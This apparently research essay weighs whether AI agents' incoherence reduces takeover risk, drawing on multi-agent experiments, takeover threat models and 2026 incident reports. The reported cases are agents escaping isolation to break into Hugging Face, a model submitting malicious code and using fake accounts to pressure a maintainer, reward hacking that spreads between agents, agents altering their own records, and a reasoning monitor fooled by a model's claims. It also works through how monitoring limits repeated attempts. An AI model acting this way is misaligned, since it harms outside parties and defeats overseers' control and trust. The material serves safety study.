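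Some of the failures looked very much like garbage-can decisions, in which the outcome depends on what happens to be present when the decision is made. When personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, one user would make a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed group runs, somebody had sent this request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of completed group runs, because the agent often ordered before the message arrived.

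The right fix depended on the setting. On the computing budget, groups of four and eight beat the coordinator when a leader ranked jobs by value. Allowing only a leader to place the group's order hardly helped, but software that blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages did. With that software, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues reran them unchanged. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised Opus 5's success rate from about 70% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

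These results partly support both views. Incoherence between agents can persist or grow as the individual models improve, which the lasting-incoherence view would predict. But modest changes to roles, instructions and software removed much of it without any change to the models. Unmanaged workspaces may have no one to make those changes.

### Where the comparison fails

People in an organization make different mistakes, which is much of the reason for asking a second person. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time when they err independently, but only 90% of the time when they always err together. Copies of one model that read the same evidence are closer to always erring together. They would seldom disagree, so they would seldom produce a discursive dilemma, but they could be unanimously wrong. Bad habits such as cheating can also spread from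 one agent to another.

Shared errors may be one reason review helped so little in Srinivasan's teams, where the author and reviewer were always the same model. The experiment included no teams with mixed models, so it can't confirm this. In any case, an audit by a copy of the same model is a weaker safeguard than an audit by an outsider.

Agents also work much faster than people. A disorganized committee may take months to make a bad decision, which leaves time for someone to object. A team of agents could place hundreds of bad orders before a weekly audit. But software can check every order as it goes out, which no human auditor would have time to do. Speed is therefore a problem mainly for companies that keep their old schedule of checks.

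The biggest difference is that developers can retrain a model. Every new class of students can fall for Tversky's gambles, because each person has to learn to avoid the mistake separately. Retraining can correct a fault in every copy that runs the new version, though it can also introduce a new fault just as widely. The long history of human inconsistency is therefore weak evidence that agents will stay inconsistent.

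It is better evidence about organizations, which can be incoherent because of how they divide work and combine decisions. Retraining a model to behave well on its own may not remove faults that appear only in a team. Developers could reward whole teams for their joint results, but they would then need to score those results and work out which of the nine agents should have spoken up.

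## Would an incoherent but capable agent be dangerous?

Human organizations have done great harm without being coherent, so an agent probably doesn't need a stable ranking of outcomes to be dangerous. But many AI safety researchers worry most about a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against people's wishes. A takeover would require much more consistency than an accident does.

### Why unstable goals are reassuring

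A takeover would presumably require a long series of steps toward the same goal. An agent would have to gather money or computing power, hide what it was doing and get past the people who tried to stop it. If the plan has 1,000 steps and the agent has a 1% chance of permanently dropping the goal at each one, it will still have the goal at the end in only about one run in 23,000. The same agent would keep its goal throughout a harmful act of 20 steps about 82% of the time. Unstable goals are therefore a much better protection against long plans than against short ones.

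Secrecy makes a long plan harder still. An agent that builds software can write its goal into its notes and look it up whenever it loses track. An agent with a hostile aim risks being caught if it does the same, because people can read the notes. Copies of the agent would also need to share the aim, because thirty agents with different wrong goals would often get in each other's way.

Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. That would be a catastrophe, but the AI would have no reason to stop people from switching it off and fixing the fault. They conclude that safety work should pay relatively more attention to reward hacking (earning a good score in a way the developers didn't want) and less to restraining a perfect optimizer.

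The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that the risk of losing control of an advanced AI is proportional to how hard such systems are to align, and that language agents make alignment much easier. A language agent receives its goal in ordinary language and stores it in text that people can read. It behaves as if it had beliefs and desires, so people can predict it much as they predict each other. They think this helps with three familiar problems: rewards that fail to capture what developers want, goals that a system learns wrongly from its training, and neural networks whose workings nobody can interpret.

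Their argument doesn't rest on incoherence, and it partly conflicts with the idea that incoherence keeps people safe. A written goal is a good guide to an agent's behavior only if the agent keeps to it. Their case is therefore strongest for an agent that is fairly coherent and whose stated aims are its real ones. It is weaker for agents trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, because their developers may have rewarded the wrong thing.

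### Harm that nobody intends

Incoherence gives no protection against accidents and probably makes them more likely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that we should expect serious accidents in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. In the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while an indicator light suggested that it had closed. The operators misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling.

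A team of agents could fail in a similar way. Suppose a hospital uses three agents to manage its drugs. One misreads a delivery date and cancels an order. Another detects that stock is low and switches patients to a substitute. A third, which checks doses, still uses the limits for the old drug. Each mistake is small and no agent has a harmful goal, but patients get the wrong dose.

Perrow classed universities as complex but loosely coupled, so a bad decision in one department rarely damages another. This may partly explain why the disorderly organizations in the garbage can model survive. Software that passes one agent's output straight to the next is more tightly coupled. Delays, spending limits and human approval would loosen the coupling, though Perrow warned that safety devices also add parts that can interact in unexpected ways.

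After an accident, unlike after a takeover, people can investigate and change the system without it resisting them. This helps little if the first accident is very large.

### Many unreliable attempts

An agent that usually fails can still be dangerous if it, or its copies, can keep trying. Suppose each attempt at something harmful has a 1% chance of success. If 1,000 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

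1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

This calculation assumes that failure costs nothing. If people can discover an attempt and stop all the others, they may do so long before one succeeds. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that somebody discovers it. If a success still counts when people discover it at the same moment, the chance that success comes first is:

P(success first) = s / (s + d − sd)

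| Chance of discovery per attempt | Chance that success comes first |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

If each attempt has a 10% chance of discovery, a series of attempts lasts only about nine on average. Good monitoring therefore protects well against an unreliable agent. It protects less well against a reliable one, because an agent that succeeds half the time will usually succeed before anyone notices.

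Monitoring also has to be fast. If 100 copies each make an attempt before anyone can react, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, even if the failures are easy to see.

However, attempts are seldom fully independent. The 1% success rate may mean that one target in a hundred has a weakness the agent can always exploit, and the rest have none. A thousand attempts on a single target would then have only a 1% chance of any success, while attempts on a thousand different targets would almost certainly include a success. The danger of repeated attempts therefore depends on how much they vary, and an agent whose behavior is erratic will vary them unintentionally.

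### Different reasons for the same harmful step

Agents with unstable or conflicting aims could still do the same harmful thing if it seemed useful for all of those aims. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reached private data before the company shut them out.

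Faults in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible to complete as instructed, but the agents still sought a passing score. METR had a language model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They cited learning how the test was scored (97 agents), finding solutions or records of earlier attempts (89), a broader interest in gaining access (66), and helping the other agents (21). Many had no clear idea how the break-in would help them.

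The agents' main reason for the attack was also mistaken. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scoring software would inspect their work and reject answers obtained improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

The group was incoherent in other ways too. Agents overwrote each other's work, made confident predictions that turned out wrong, and in one case allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step. One agent vetoed an email to a researcher because it would have been manipulative, though the group was using stolen access at the time. Yet the project continued after losing individual agents. The agent that started the main message board was running out of budget, so it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and more time. A shared record helped the group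 keep pursuing its goal when a single agent might not have.

This conduct was repeated rather than random. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack took part in it. These agents were reading the same messages, so their decisions were not independent, and they were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. But other agents had started an unsanctioned message board five hours earlier, and researchers told METR that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May. METR cautions that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes.

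The break-in is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, the more general idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources. These agents had nearly the same goal, a passing score, and almost all were copies of one model. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the idea in 2024 and found gaps in the argument that an AI's goals will lead it to harmful means. Gallow accepts that the idea contains "grains of truth" but thinks people vastly overstate it when they conclude that catastrophe is the default outcome. His criticism is a good reason not to assume that any half-coherent agent will seek power, but it doesn't apply to a case like this, where one step looked useful to hundreds of agents at once.

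### When judgment and conduct come apart

An agent can also be incoherent by doing things it judges to be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found an example that same month, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, according to the report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed.

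Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs, about one in five. If both counts cover the same runs, the other models did this in only one of 79. At first glance, Mythos 5 seems to go wrong sometimes by chance.

Simulated repetitions of the incident suggest a more regular pattern. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They saw similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The model's conduct was fairly consistent across runs, even though it was inconsistent with the model's stated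 judgment.

Anthropic found the same pattern when it investigated four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The test instructions had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with the same name and attacked the company in four runs. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

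A model's restraint was sometimes random. One research model stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

The errors in reasoning also leaned in one direction. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5, piece by piece, the evidence that the model had seen during its incident. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. The original tended to believe whatever allowed it to continue the task, which is bias in the terms of Hägele and colleagues. If its mistakes had been random, it would have stopped for no good reason about as often as it carried on for no good reason.

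These incidents both support and weaken Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, so people could read what the agents were trying to do. But reading the reasoning was not enough to prevent harm. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, the monitor also accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated.

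How often such conduct occurs depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe as these four, which took place in seven runs. The behavior was very rare across all transcripts, but it happened most of the time in a situation like the one that produced the worst incident.

The agents could not succeed by permitted means. According to Cyber Daily, AISI explained that a faulty setup had left its challenge without an apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive approaches. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also had impossible tasks. In these cases the agents kept pursuing their goal when they should have given up, and better goal persistence alone would have made them more dangerous.

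### How a fluke becomes a habit

A single agent's lapse matters more if other agents copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents do this, using programming problems that each contained a faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and told them to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of a single OpenAI model, and counted how many cheated.

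When agents worked alone, cheating was close to random, with 7% of them cheating. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated.

Even if each agent has only a 7% chance of cheating, a team of 16 working independently has a 69% chance of including at least one that cheats. If the other agents can see that the cheat was accepted, nearly all of them may follow. This seriously weakens the argument that scattered errors are safer because copies will not all fail alike, since copies that fail differently at first may come to fail in the same way.

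Catching the first cheat did not always prevent later ones. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected work also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. When the warning came before anyone had ruled on a cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the system had accepted it.

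Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. The cheating seems to have depended mostly on what was in the context window, so these agents were prompt-bound, as the lasting-incoherence view describes. This made them unlikely to sustain a conspiracy, but it also let a bad example spread quickly.

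The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Training may explain this, although Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying such cheats than an OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often outbreaks of cheating begin in ordinary use.

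### Neither a meltdown nor a coup

In the 2026 cases, agents harmed or endangered outsiders while trying to complete a task or pass a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's evaluation was a milder example of the same behavior. These cases fit neither of the two pictures usual in this debate, since the agents were not distracted, as the AI reading poetry was, and nobody has shown that they wanted power for its own sake. Hägele and colleagues allowed for such cases when they warned that agents could still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that training had rewarded.

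This kind of harm is easier to prevent than a takeover. Developers can repair impossible tasks, reward agents for reporting them, and cut test systems off from the internet. The agents in the Hugging Face incident put much more effort into fooling the scoring software than into deceiving people. But their methods for fooling software could also mislead people who later read the same records. METR estimated that about 7% of the agents it studied had altered parts of their own records, apparently as small tests.

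### Could coherence arrive suddenly?

People who rely on incoherence for safety need to know how long it will last. The compounding formula suggests it could disappear quickly. Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.99% would take it from almost never completing a 1,000-step plan without error to doing so 90% of the time. Someone tracking only completed plans would see almost none until shortly before they became common.

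Changing the scaffold can have a similar effect without new training, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC Prize Foundation's games. Developers who had judged the model safe because it kept losing track would then have had to reassess it.

Sudden results can have gradual causes, though. Time horizons have grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, so people who measure them have some warning, if only a few months. Agents also become coherent mainly in the work that training rewards, and being able to finish a week of programming doesn't give an agent a reason to attack anyone. The incidents suggest a more immediate worry, that an agent will apply the same persistence to whatever it is trying to do, including passing a test by forbidden means.

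METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

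METR's judgment is compatible with the reassuring argument, since difficulty carrying out a long plan is one kind of limited capability. But it implies that the reassurance is temporary, because customers want agents that can finish long jobs and developers are working hard to remove that limit.

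## Which observations would tell the two views apart?

If incoherence is part of what keeps agents safe, people need to know when it is ending. The two views lead to different predictions about each new generation of models, so researchers can test most of the points in dispute.

| Test | Closing-gap view predicts | Lasting-incoherence view predicts | Counts against the closing-gap view | Counts against the lasting-incoherence view |
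|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon divided by 50% time horizon | Steady or rising | Falling, as agents attempt harder work without becoming dependable | A fall over several generations, whichever curve researchers fit | A steady or rising ratio on tasks with measured human times |
| Variance share of errors, on tasks equally hard for each model | Steady or falling | Rising | A clear rise in newer models | A clear fall in newer models |
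| Failure rate per hour during a long run | Level or falling, because agents repair mistakes | Rising, because mistakes build up | A rise in the newest models when only the length changes | A level or falling rate in very long runs |
| Results after a change of wording or scaffold | Differences shrink | Differences persist | Newer models lose as much as older ones | Newer models lose almost nothing, even on open-ended tasks |
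| Whether stated preferences predict action | The link strengthens | The link stays weak | Ever more consistent answers with no effect on the work | Models work harder for outcomes they rank highly, without instructions to do so |
| Gap between checkable and judgment tasks | Narrows after a delay | Persists or widens | Judgment scores stall while checkable scores rise | Judgment scores rise as fast, without special training |
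| Unintended conduct in separate runs | Becomes rare, and what remains takes one form | Continues, and differs from run to run | Scattered misconduct in the most capable models | The same misconduct in most runs of the same situation |

Results so far are mixed. The performance loss when instructions arrive in pieces has shrunk only from 39% to 33%, which favors the lasting-incoherence view. But Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of simulated repeats of one incident, which is too regular to fit that view. Repeats are separate observations only if the agents act independently. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, so 700 of them taking the same step is closer to one observation than to 700.

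On METR's corrected figures, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon fell from 0.36 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6. This fall would favor the lasting-incoherence view, but it depends on letting the steepness of the fitted curve differ between models. When METR compared ways of fitting the data in March 2026, a single steepness for all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures. A shared steepness makes the ratio the same for every model, about 0.19 on METR's figures. If horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would then reach 80% success on a given kind of task roughly nine months after they reach 50%. Reliability on any fixed task would keep improving, but agents would remain just as unreliable on tasks at the edge of their ability.

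The second test needs tasks of equal difficulty because, on pass-or-fail tasks, the variance share depends heavily on how often a model succeeds. Researchers could give each model tasks that it completes half the time on average. The share would then range from 0 (the model always completes half the tasks and never the rest) to 0.5 (every task is a coin toss). Item-response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this matching possible by putting test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Nguyen and Fithian have already estimated difficulty in this way for METR's 228 tasks. Hägele and colleagues compared models of different sizes on fixed sets of questions, so their mixed results on size don't settle the matter.

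The preference test matters less to the closing-gap view than the table suggests, because a perfectly reliable agent could follow its instructions without having any preferences of its own. The current finding is that models do no better work for outcomes they rank highly. This counts only against the stronger claim that models' own values are turning into goals.

METR's ratings of judgment tasks measure quality rather than consistency. To measure coherence on these tasks, researchers would have to ask an agent for the same judgment several times and check whether its answers agree.

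### Confounds

A saturated benchmark, where the best models fail few tasks, can give misleading results on several of these tests. METR recounted every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The new results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. This change would more than double the ratio in the first test.

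There is also too little data on long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and excluding its public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. *How to game the METR plot* notes that a developer could gain a lot from luck or overfitting on a few long tasks. Saturation also distorts the mix of errors. If 2 answer keys in 100 are wrong and a model gets the other 98 tasks right every time, all its recorded errors are systematic errors caused by the answer keys.

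Cheating affects the results differently, because METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure. A model that cheats less will therefore get a longer horizon even if it is no better at keeping to a plan. This may be happening now, since Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If one generation cheats in 10% of runs and the next in 1%, the success rate can rise by up to nine percentage points for that reason alone. Counting cheats as successes would be worse, since an agent that cheated every time would look perfectly consistent. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting cheating as a separate outcome.

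Data from inside companies has a selection problem. The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cover the tasks that employees handed to agents, and employees presumably change what they hand over as agents improve. If half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, an agent that completes 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones succeeds on 50% overall. A better agent might complete 90% and 35%, but if employees now give it four hard tasks for every easy one, its overall success rate falls to 46%. A fairer comparison would draw tasks at random from a list made before anyone decided who should do them, and give the same tasks to every generation of agents.

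The last confound is a better scaffold that passes for a better model. Before a full evaluation, METR tries a new model on a small set of tasks and chooses a scaffold to suit it, such as Claude Code or Codex. That is reasonable for finding out what the model can do, but it means that the model and the software around it may change together. Running every model in every scaffold would separate them, as in this invented example:

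| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% |
| New model | 50% | 85% |

The new model adds 10 points in the old scaffold and 25 in the new one, but somebody who saw only the rise from 40% to 85% might credit it with all 45. The distinction hardly matters to a shop owner, but it does to someone forecasting how the next model will do in the same scaffold.

### A decisive experiment

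Most existing data compare short tasks with different, longer ones, which may also be harder. A better experiment would make the work longer without making any part of it harder, and would match the work to each model's ability.

A test of the two views could use three generations of models from OpenAI (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5). Each model would run in two scaffolds, a simple one that all six share and its developer's newest scaffold.

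The agents would work on 30 software projects and 30 simulated shops. Each would have 50 stages of about an hour of human work, or somewhat more than a working week in total. The opening instructions would state a goal and a few limits, for example that the shop must always keep $500 in reserve. Later stages would depend on those limits and on promises the agent had made along the way. Automatic tests would score the software. Experienced shopkeepers would score a sample of the shops' decisions without knowing which model had made them. The order of the stages would vary between runs, so that each stage came early in some and late in others.

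Fresh copies of each model would also attempt every stage on its own, with a short and accurate handover note in place of the agent's own history. In pilot runs, the researchers would pick stages that the model completes about 90% of the time in this form. All six models would then start with the same accuracy on a single stage, though the strongest would be doing much harder work. The main measure would be:

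Persistence ratio = success rate on stages 41–50 of a run / success rate on the same stages alone

An agent that completes 90% of these stages when each is run alone, and 72% when they come at the end of a long run, scores 72/90, or 0.8. An agent that makes mistakes but stays coherent throughout the run scores 1, because it fails just as often when it starts fresh.

Each model would do 600 runs on each kind of work, with two wordings of the instructions and five repeats of each combination, for a total of 7,200 runs across all six models. The figures below only illustrate the results we would expect from the oldest and newest models under each position.

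| Position | Software, oldest to newest | Shops, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|
| Closing-gap view | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.60 to 0.95 |
| Lasting-incoherence view | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.60 or lower |
| Coherence rises only where training rewards it | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.60 to 0.65 |

The researchers should also commit to thresholds in advance. They might agree that the closing-gap view fails if the newest models stay below 0.8 in the shops in both scaffolds, and that the lasting-incoherence view fails if they exceed 0.95. A result between 0.8 and 0.95 would not settle the question.

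The same runs could serve most of the other tests. Researchers could use the five repeats to measure what share of the errors comes from variance at equal difficulty, and compare the two wordings and scaffolds to see how much each matters. They could plant a flaw in the scoring of one stage to see whether agents that can't communicate exploit it in the same way. They could also tell half the agents that the profits will go to a cause their model ranked high, and the other half that the profits will go to one it ranked low. In extra runs, they could restate the goal and limits just before the late stages. If that brought the ratio back to 1, the agents had only lost track of the goal and limits, and a scaffold could fix the problem.

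The main weaknesses are that simulated customers are easier to resist than real ones and that a model may suspect it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with its vending machine. A smaller set of runs in which people are paid to persuade the agents to exceed their limits would help with the first problem but not the second.

### The forecasting record

People who forecast agents' abilities have made some large mistakes in the past two years. On January 14, 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. By March 5 she considered her forecast much too conservative, and her new guess was over 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached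 about 12 hours, so one doubling in the remaining ten months would bring the horizon to 24 hours, and even at the old pace a doubling took only seven months.

In November, Faisal reported about a working week, or 40 hours. That is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess, although METR had changed its set of tasks in between.

Other forecasts were also too low. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would start slowing that year as reinforcement learning took up more of developers' computing budgets, but growth had not slowed by November. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* cites an earlier forecast that models answering without a reasoning trace would reach a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026.

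At 80% success, a prominent forecast was instead too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, put the 80% horizon at about four hours at the end of 2025, according to a commenter who replied to tdo. Opus 4.6 reached about one hour in February 2026. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% figures are now more than 110 times the horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

None of these misses by itself refutes a claim about coherence. Cotra extended a trend line and assumed nothing about why agents fail, so her error shows only that the trend sped up. An agent can also gain a longer 50% horizon and still be erratic. Of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

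Very long horizons may be even weaker evidence about a single agent. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", which a team could divide up and track in writing. If that were fully true, agents that consistently managed 80-hour tasks could keep a project going for years, even though no single agent had kept to a goal for more than two weeks. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they work on.

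How much a surprising result should change someone's mind depends on how unlikely each view made it. Sohl-Dickstein's version of the lasting-incoherence view allows agents to become more effective while becoming less coherent, so it doesn't imply short horizons. Someone who starts undecided might give a horizon above 24 hours an 80% chance on the closing-gap view and a 60% chance on the other. Seeing one should then raise their confidence in the closing-gap view only from 50% to 57%. A long horizon is much stronger evidence against LeCun's claim that errors will make long outputs fail unless developers redesign the models, because that claim implies a limit on how long a task agents can finish.
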